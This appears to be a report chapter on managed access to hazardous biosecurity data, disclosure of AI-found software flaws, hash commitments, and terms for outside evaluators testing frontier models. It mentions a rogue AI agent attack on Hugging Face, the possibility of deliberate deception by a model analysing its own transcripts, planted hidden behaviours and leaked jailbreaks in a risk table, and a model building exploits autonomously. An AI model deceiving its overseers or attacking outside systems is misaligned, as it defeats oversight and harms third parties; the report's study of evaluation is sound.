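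The researchers chose managed access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. An expert biosecurity committee reviews each applicant's identity, affiliation and intended use. Successful applicants sign an individual agreement, which includes a promise of confidentiality, before they receive anything. This case-by-case review is more specific than the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, which describe broad audiences.

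IBBIS holds its material in several tiers, with low-risk summaries in the lowest, sensitive technical data in the middle ones, and the most critical software in the highest. This order makes sense because the software, like a modified model, could probably produce new hazardous material.

The project used open-source design tools, so a capable biologist could rebuild much of the software without applying to IBBIS. The restrictions would still slow that person down, and they deny everyone else a finished version. Restricting the design tools themselves would go further, and *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out an approach. That approach would be much harder to apply to tools that people have already downloaded.

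The scheme allows IBBIS to declassify material when the risks subside. Microsoft's description gives no date or test for declassification. In a relevant study, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues tried the redesign process in a laboratory with harmless proteins. The results suggest that the tested tools may not be good enough to keep a protein working while changing it enough to evade updated software.

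That is a reason to relax the restrictions, but design tools are improving, and the researchers expect this to make current screening methods less effective. IBBIS should therefore review each tier separately. A list of variants that don't work may be safe to release, while the software becomes more dangerous when someone combines it with a better design tool.

### How the scheme has worked since

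The main evidence is a follow-up study by many of the same researchers, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026). It tested whether four screening tools could still recognise redesigned sequences that had been cut into short pieces. Two of the tools did well without further changes, and the other two improved in newer versions.

The researchers published these findings, their methods and charts of the results. They withheld the files that record how each tool judged about 870,000 pieces, because anyone could use them to look up which pieces had got through. Readers can request the files from IBBIS. The researchers were therefore still using the scheme nine months after the first paper, and it did not stop them from publishing a useful result.

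This is weak evidence that the scheme works for outsiders, because the same team produced both studies. IBBIS does not appear to have published how many people have applied, how many it has turned down or how long decisions take. No one outside the team appears to have published a replication using the restricted files.

### Sharing private biology benchmarks

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about problems in virology experiments. SecureBio keeps the test private but lets AI developers use it. Most applicants are well-known companies, so SecureBio can easily check who they are. It has more reason to worry that the questions will later end up in training data or logs.

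A developer that runs such a test itself can try every version of a model, including helpful-only versions that it doesn't want to share, but it needs the answers as well as the questions. If the test's owner runs the test through the developer's interface, the owner can keep the answers private but needs access to a version of the model that won't refuse. Both arrangements are in use, since OpenAI and SecureBio each ran biology tests on GPT-6 Astra.

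SecureBio does not appear to have published the terms on which it shares its test. Useful terms would include a ban on training models on the test, a limit on who can open the files, and a date for deleting them. SecureBio could also require the harder answer format, which showed a difference between OpenAI's o3 and o1 that the easier format did not.

### Giving maintainers time to fix a flaw

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maintainers privately, give them time to fix it, and then publish. This practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, has become part of dangerous-capability testing because models now find previously unknown flaws.

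Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's researchers searched for unknown flaws partly because a model can't have memorised them. But each flaw found this way leaves the users of a real program exposed until its maintainers fix it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

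Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new target times for flaws that the company reports on or after 1 January 2027. The previous policy's 90-day deadline still applies to earlier reports.

| Situation | When Anthropic aims to publish |
|---|---|
| Critical or high severity, no patch | 30 days after reporting the flaw |
| Lower severity, no patch | 45 days after reporting it |
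| Maintainer is making progress and asks for more time | Up to 14 days later than the usual deadline |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days after reporting it, or 14 if the maintainer needs longer |
| Patch available | Full technical details about 30 days after the patch |

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadlines for publishing software flaws. OpenAI usually publishes only after the software's maintainer agrees, but it may publish without agreement in some cases, such as when attackers are using the flaw or the maintainer doesn't respond. Having no fixed deadline protects users of software that is difficult to fix, but fixed deadlines put more pressure on slow maintainers and let users take precautions even if no patch is coming.

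The argument for shorter deadlines is that other people with capable models may find the same flaws. In June 2026, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* several cases where a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report, perhaps because someone else had found the flaw first. But a deadline only helps if maintainers can meet it. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws by 2 November and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the reports were only days old, but maintainers were clearly far behind.

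Anthropic also has a large backlog. Garrity counted 23,019 possible flaws, of which Anthropic had reported 1,596. By November the total had risen to 37,966, and the number unreported had grown from about 21,400 to 32,900. Many of these will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms. Anthropic must protect the rest as hazardous material, and the maintainers who could fix these flaws don't yet know about them.

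Users remain exposed after a patch is released until they install it. An attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack people who have not updated. Mythos Preview developed such attacks without human help, starting from a flaw's public identifier and a reference to the code change. One complete attack took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Anthropic's 30-day wait after a patch therefore gives users little protection against an attacker with a similar model, though it slows less capable attackers.

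### Proving that a finding existed

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding details made some of their claims hard to verify. Their solution was to publish a cryptographic hash of each withheld document that they mentioned. The process is simple:

1. Anthropic writes a document about the flaw and hashes it, which turns it into a fixed-length code.
2. It publishes the code and keeps the document private.
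3. After the maintainers fix the flaw or the deadline passes, it publishes the document.
4. Anyone can hash the document and check that the result matches the earlier code.

To cheat, Anthropic would have to prepare two documents with the same hash in advance. For the 224-bit hashes in the April announcement, this would take around 10^33 attempts. Hashes also hide these documents much better than they hide the short answers in a hashed answer key, because nobody can guess a long technical report word for word.

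Anthropic now does this on a larger scale. Its public ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Before Anthropic notifies a program's maintainer, an entry contains only the hash and a date. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery, but it doesn't name the program or the type of flaw until the disclosure period ends. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check a published document against its entry.

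A hash proves that a file existed but not that it contained anything useful. Carlini and colleagues point out that the file could have been empty. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared in public, so an outsider who wants firm proof of the date needs an independent copy of the ledger from that time.

A company could also publish thousands of hashes and later reveal only its best findings. Anthropic's rules make this easier to spot, because the company never removes a hash and it marks the entries it withdraws. Outsiders can therefore count the entries it has not revealed, but they can't learn what was in them.

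The system also depends on the company revealing its entries on time. Garrity found ten entries that had passed the 90-day deadline without being revealed, and another 168 that would reach it within a month. The ledger had hardly changed in its first three weeks. Anthropic has since updated it several times and published details of many flaws. This answers part of the criticism, but the totals don't show how many entries were revealed late.

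Hashes could also help with biology tests whose details should never become public. Before testing, a developer could publish hashes of its answer key and of the scores that would change its conclusion. A vetted reviewer could later read the originals and confirm that the developer had not altered them. The developer should add a long random string to each entry before hashing, since someone could otherwise guess a short one such as "threshold: 50%".

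### Why biology needs longer restrictions

Once everyone has installed a patch, the details of a software flaw are mostly no longer useful to attackers. Fixing a biological hazard might require a new vaccine or treatment, which could take years and might not reach everyone. Much of the information about how to cause harm would still be correct.

DNA screening falls in between, because its software can be updated but the underlying biology doesn't change. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi add in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that flaws in these tools, unlike typical software flaws, tend to be shared. If one company's software misses a sequence, its competitors' may too, so publishing the flaw after the first company's update could expose the others. Flaws also come from changes in biological understanding and problems in public databases, so no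 single update can fix them all.

The Paraphrase Project delayed disclosing the part that software companies could fix and used managed access for the part they couldn't. This seems a better model for biology than a fixed 90-day deadline. A deadline for telling screening companies about a flaw would still be useful, as long as the underlying data weren't automatically released when it passed.

### Gatekeepers, costs and leaks

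Managed access gives a few people the power to decide who can check a result. Committees have to judge applicants they don't know, and an employer's reputation is an easy way to do it. For its most sensitive research data, the University of Bristol's *Accessing research data held in the repository* requires the applicant's institution to sign the agreement. This makes the institution accountable as well as the researcher, but it shuts out independent researchers and could disadvantage people at small organisations. It also doesn't show that the applicant is trustworthy, since people with bad intentions can work at good universities.

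A steward may also have an interest in the outcome. Tessa Alexanian, a technical lead at IBBIS according to Microsoft Research, co-wrote both screening studies with employees of companies that make or use the software. A critic who suspected the updates were weaker than reported would have to ask IBBIS for the evidence. Nothing suggests that IBBIS has treated anyone unfairly, but it could reassure critics by publishing how many applicants it refuses and, in general terms, why, and by letting applicants appeal to someone with no connection to the studies.

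Software companies have faced a similar complaint. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners through Project Glasswing, under confidentiality agreements. People outside the group ran many of the same programs but could not prepare for flaws they hadn't heard about. In May 2026 Anthropic loosened the agreements. Tech Brew quotes the company as explaining that the partners had originally asked for them, and that wider sharing would now do more for defence. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, regulators had privately pressed for the change because the programme excluded most financial supervisors.

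Vetting also costs money for as long as the restrictions last. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and access decisions indefinitely, and the scheme provides for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. To use invented figures, a scheme that cost $50,000 a year and spent 4% of its endowment annually would need an endowment of $1.25 million. A large company can afford that, but a university team with one hazardous dataset probably can't, so it would make sense for several projects to share a steward.

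Leaks are the hardest problem because an agreement lets the steward punish a researcher but not retrieve a file. Hidden marks may reveal who leaked a copy, but only after the leak. For the most hazardous tier, a trusted research environment would be safer, because the software would stay on the steward's computers. Researchers would have less freedom to experiment, and the steward would have to pay for the computers and for checking results. The restrictions and expense seem reasonable for software that could help someone evade DNA screening, but unnecessary for the low-risk summaries.

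## What outside evaluators may see and publish

When a developer lets an outside evaluator test an unreleased model, it doesn't want the evaluator to steal the model or learn how it works. The evaluator wants to keep its questions from the developer, because they could end up in the next model's training data. But someone has to bring the model and the questions together, and every way of doing so requires some trust.

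The developer usually also has some control over what the evaluator may publish. In 2026, three disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic were about what outsiders could see or reveal.

### Five ways to bring a model and a test together

| Arrangement | What the developer must trust | What the evaluator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | The evaluator's staff, passwords and storage | That the developer won't keep the questions, and that the right model is answering |
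| Work on the developer's premises | That visitors won't pass on what they learn | That staff provide all the relevant data |
| Supervised data room | The people who watch the room | That the computer holds the real model, and that nobody copies the test |
| Handing over the test | Only that the test is sound and its software is safe | That the developer runs it properly, reports the true score and doesn't train on it |
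| Secure hardware | The chip's maker and the program that runs the test | The same, and that the model inside is the one the developer will release |

In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator sends questions through a remote interface and the developer never hands over the weights. But the evaluator can't see which model is answering, and a thief with a stolen key could use the model. An early Apollo Research security policy describes a partial precaution, internal software that can hide a model's name and maker so that Apollo's own researchers see only "model 1".

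Having evaluators work on the developer's premises keeps the files there, but the evaluators still remember what they saw. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. It suggests safeguards used in other industries, such as escorts, document rooms and temporary accounts that expire automatically.

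For tests that need to examine a model's internal workings, Apollo was willing to use an air-gapped data room at the developer's offices, with someone watching at all times. This protects the developer well against theft, but the evaluator has to run its tests in a room the developer controls, probably without many of its usual tools.

Apollo also offered to share some of its tests so that developers could run them in-house, with oversight if necessary. The developer then doesn't have to expose its model, but the evaluator loses control of the test and the result. As a compromise, the evaluator can hand over only the part of the software that interacts with the model and keep the rest.

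### Hardware that hides both secrets

A secure enclave is a protected area inside a computer chip that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A test could use one to create the kind of isolated environment that *Double Blind Evals* proposes:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that runs the test and outputs only a score.
2. The chip loads the program into the enclave and produces a signed hash of it.
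3. Each side checks that the hash matches the program it agreed to.
4. The developer sends the encrypted model and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions, with keys that only this program can use.
5. The program runs the test, releases the score and erases everything else.

An evaluator could not use the score to extract a model's weights, because a whole number from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits of information, while the weights of gpt-oss-120b take up about 520 billion bits. The developer learns very little about the questions from the score for the same reason.

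But a score alone can mislead. GPT-6 Astra's result on the Tacit Knowledge test, for example, depended heavily on how OpenAI counted refusals. The program could count refusals separately if the two sides thought of it beforehand, but transcripts are most useful for finding problems that nobody expected. The evaluator also needs proof that the developer didn't load a weaker model. The enclave could output a hash of the weights, which an inspector could later compare with a hash of the released model's weights.

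Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical alternative, let one side prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data it used. According to *Expanding External Access*, both methods probably need to become more efficient on large computations, and easier to operate, before evaluators can rely on them at scale. Secure enclaves also still require everyone involved to be online at the same time, according to 2024 work by Trask and colleagues that the paper cites. Two organisations could accept that for an important test. Efficiency is probably the bigger obstacle for the largest models, because they run on many chips at once.

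### Model access, information and time

Evaluators and companies often use "access" loosely, which makes evaluations hard to compare. *Expanding External Access* distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing.

With black-box access, an evaluator can send questions and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access is complete and includes the ability to retrain the model. The paper defines three levels by combining these types of access with different amounts of information.

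| Level | Model access | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The levels are meant to define in practical terms the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice calls for, since the code itself doesn't. The paper matches AL1 to what the code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. This matching is the researchers' own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

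Deeper access makes a test less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also gives the evaluator more to leak. Careful analysis of word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and white-box access would let an outsider make a helpful-only version. The paper proposes letting evaluators use some of the techniques that deeper access allows through an interface, without receiving the weights.

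Time is probably the easiest of the three for developers to grant. Two extra weeks expose few secrets that the first week didn't, and they let evaluators fix a faulty test or investigate a strange score. The extra time does occupy the developer's staff and may delay a release. Apollo and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the paper's longest time category is more than 20 working days.

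### The RUSI framework

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, drawing on 39 experts and three workshops. The report begins by identifying seven security risks that could lead to someone using a model as a weapon. The illustrative examples below are not RUSI's.

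| Risk | What it could look like in a dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|
| Model theft | A tester with white-box access copies the weights |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone trains a cheaper model on answers collected during the test |
| Model manipulation | A tester who can retrain the model plants a hidden behaviour in it |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | A trick that defeats the model's refusals leaks from the evaluator's notes |
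| Accidental exposure | Someone files a sensitive transcript in the wrong database |
| Credential compromise | A thief steals the evaluator's key |
| Access persistence | The key still works after the evaluation ends |

The framework then rates the severity of each risk for six types of access, including sending queries, examining the model's internals and using the developer's computers. This produces 42 provisional ratings. They are more useful than a single ranking of evaluators from trusted to untrusted, because a company can address the particular risk that an evaluation creates. For example, an expiry date is a better remedy for a forgotten key than a ban on outside testing.

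Hurel and colleagues divide the remedies into technical, procedural and contractual measures, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. They want the industry to agree on common terms and tiers of access, adopt shared security standards, and revise the framework as threats change.

METR's two security incidents in 2026 involved a stolen key and misfiled transcripts, so at least two of the seven risks are not just theoretical. Most of the listed risks concern damage to the developer, and contamination of the evaluator's test is not listed by name. Google supported the project, which may or may not have influenced that emphasis. The framework also does not cover open models or access by government regulators.

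### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. METR took no payment, but used free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its analysis.

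The investigators had seven questions to answer, including one they added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data. They also could not question the main model involved, which the company had locked away. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and eventually supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR checked the set's coverage by picking 100 of the models' messages at random and looking for the transcripts they came from. It concluded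 that the set covered the models that had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages.

The text was far too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models under investigation. METR acknowledged that it could not rule out deliberate deception in this model's analysis. A model from another company would have been more independent, but using one would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

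OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. To protect its intellectual property, it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, down from more than 100 in METR's private report. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some information about how the main model was trained and used, and METR noted these removals in the text.

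The two organisations were broadly satisfied with the arrangement. METR thanked OpenAI for its openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong forum accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted evaluators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. They also wanted a law requiring this if companies refused.

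Both views have some support. OpenAI could have ended the inquiry after two days, but it twice let the investigators return, and the extra data significantly changed their report. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the outside analysis ran to 91 pages, while OpenAI's own report ran to 37 and included no examples of the messages its models had sent. Still, the questions most likely to embarrass OpenAI's management were outside the agreed scope.

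### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the inquiry.

ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's explanation that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It did not say what information was involved. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

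The researchers dispute this. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said he was told, without details or anything in writing, that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its models think. Balesni was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean OpenAI suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In their joint letter, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

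Outsiders can't settle this from the public evidence. An employee can break a confidentiality rule for good reasons, and a company can enforce a real rule selectively. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons not to publish the details of a personnel case, but without them, outsiders can't check its account.

The dispute affects outside evaluation in the same way whoever is right. METR's investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers to understand the incident and the data. Employees who don't know which answer could get them fired will probably give shorter answers. A written list of what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both the company's secrets and the staff. OpenAI said it still intended to bring in outside assessors and was finalising their contracts.

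### Anthropic's three tiers

A week later, Anthropic announced terms that went further in some respects. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, describes three tiers of evaluator.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
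| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

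Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A source later told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open in the negotiations.

SecureBio, which was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has the weakest right to publish. Caution makes sense with this subject, but requiring approval also restricts criticism that contains nothing hazardous. The redaction rules in the upper tiers would be enough to prevent the publication of a dangerous procedure. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

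### The redacted evidence of November

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The project was separate from the new tier system and had less generous terms, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed employees.

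METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would have been commercially harmful and could have given others "a roadmap" for going faster, worsening the risks that worried METR.

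According to METR's account, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal for such an important question. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

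McCandlish's safety argument is plausible, because knowing which methods work would save a rival a lot of searching. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had a commercial interest in keeping the same facts secret. Either motive would lead to the same redactions, so readers can't tell from them which mattered more. Anthropic could make the safety argument more convincing by showing the full evidence to a second evaluator or a government agency, neither of which would use it to build a competing model.

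### What a redaction statement proves

METR now puts a short statement in its major reports on whether the developer removed anything important to its conclusions. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its first pilot tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to reveal its findings to anyone outside the companies.

Statements about redactions have varied from case to case. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed the redacted material, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and confirmed that none of it affected METR's conclusions. The August report on OpenAI included a similar assurance, except for redactions described in the text. In November, METR wrote that Anthropic had removed much of its best evidence, and added a table showing which key evidence it could and could not discuss.

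The November statement is the best reason to believe METR's other statements, because it was unwelcome to a company that had given METR unusually good access. METR's reassurances would be nearly worthless if every company received the same one. METR also criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration.

Even an honest statement by an evaluator covers only what it saw. After the first visit for its OpenAI report, METR had about 285 transcripts, less than a quarter of the number it eventually reviewed. If it had published then, it could truthfully have written that OpenAI had redacted nothing important. Readers therefore also need to know how the evaluator got its data and what the developer refused to provide. METR disclosed much of this in August, and in October it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure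 of redactions and limits on access.

What counts as "important" is also a matter of judgment. A detail that made no difference to METR might have led another expert to a different conclusion. A redaction statement does not establish whether the company was right to remove something, although METR has sometimes addressed that separately. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the company's redactions justified on balance. METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 report did not assess whether leaving out the non-public evidence was appropriate.

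The hardest thing to check is whether an evaluator softened its report to keep its access. METR wrote in August that it needs good relationships with companies and had worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its main conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, so any evaluator that depends on their invitations will face the same pressure. A legal right to investigate serious incidents would remove much of this pressure, because a company could not respond to a critical report by refusing future access.
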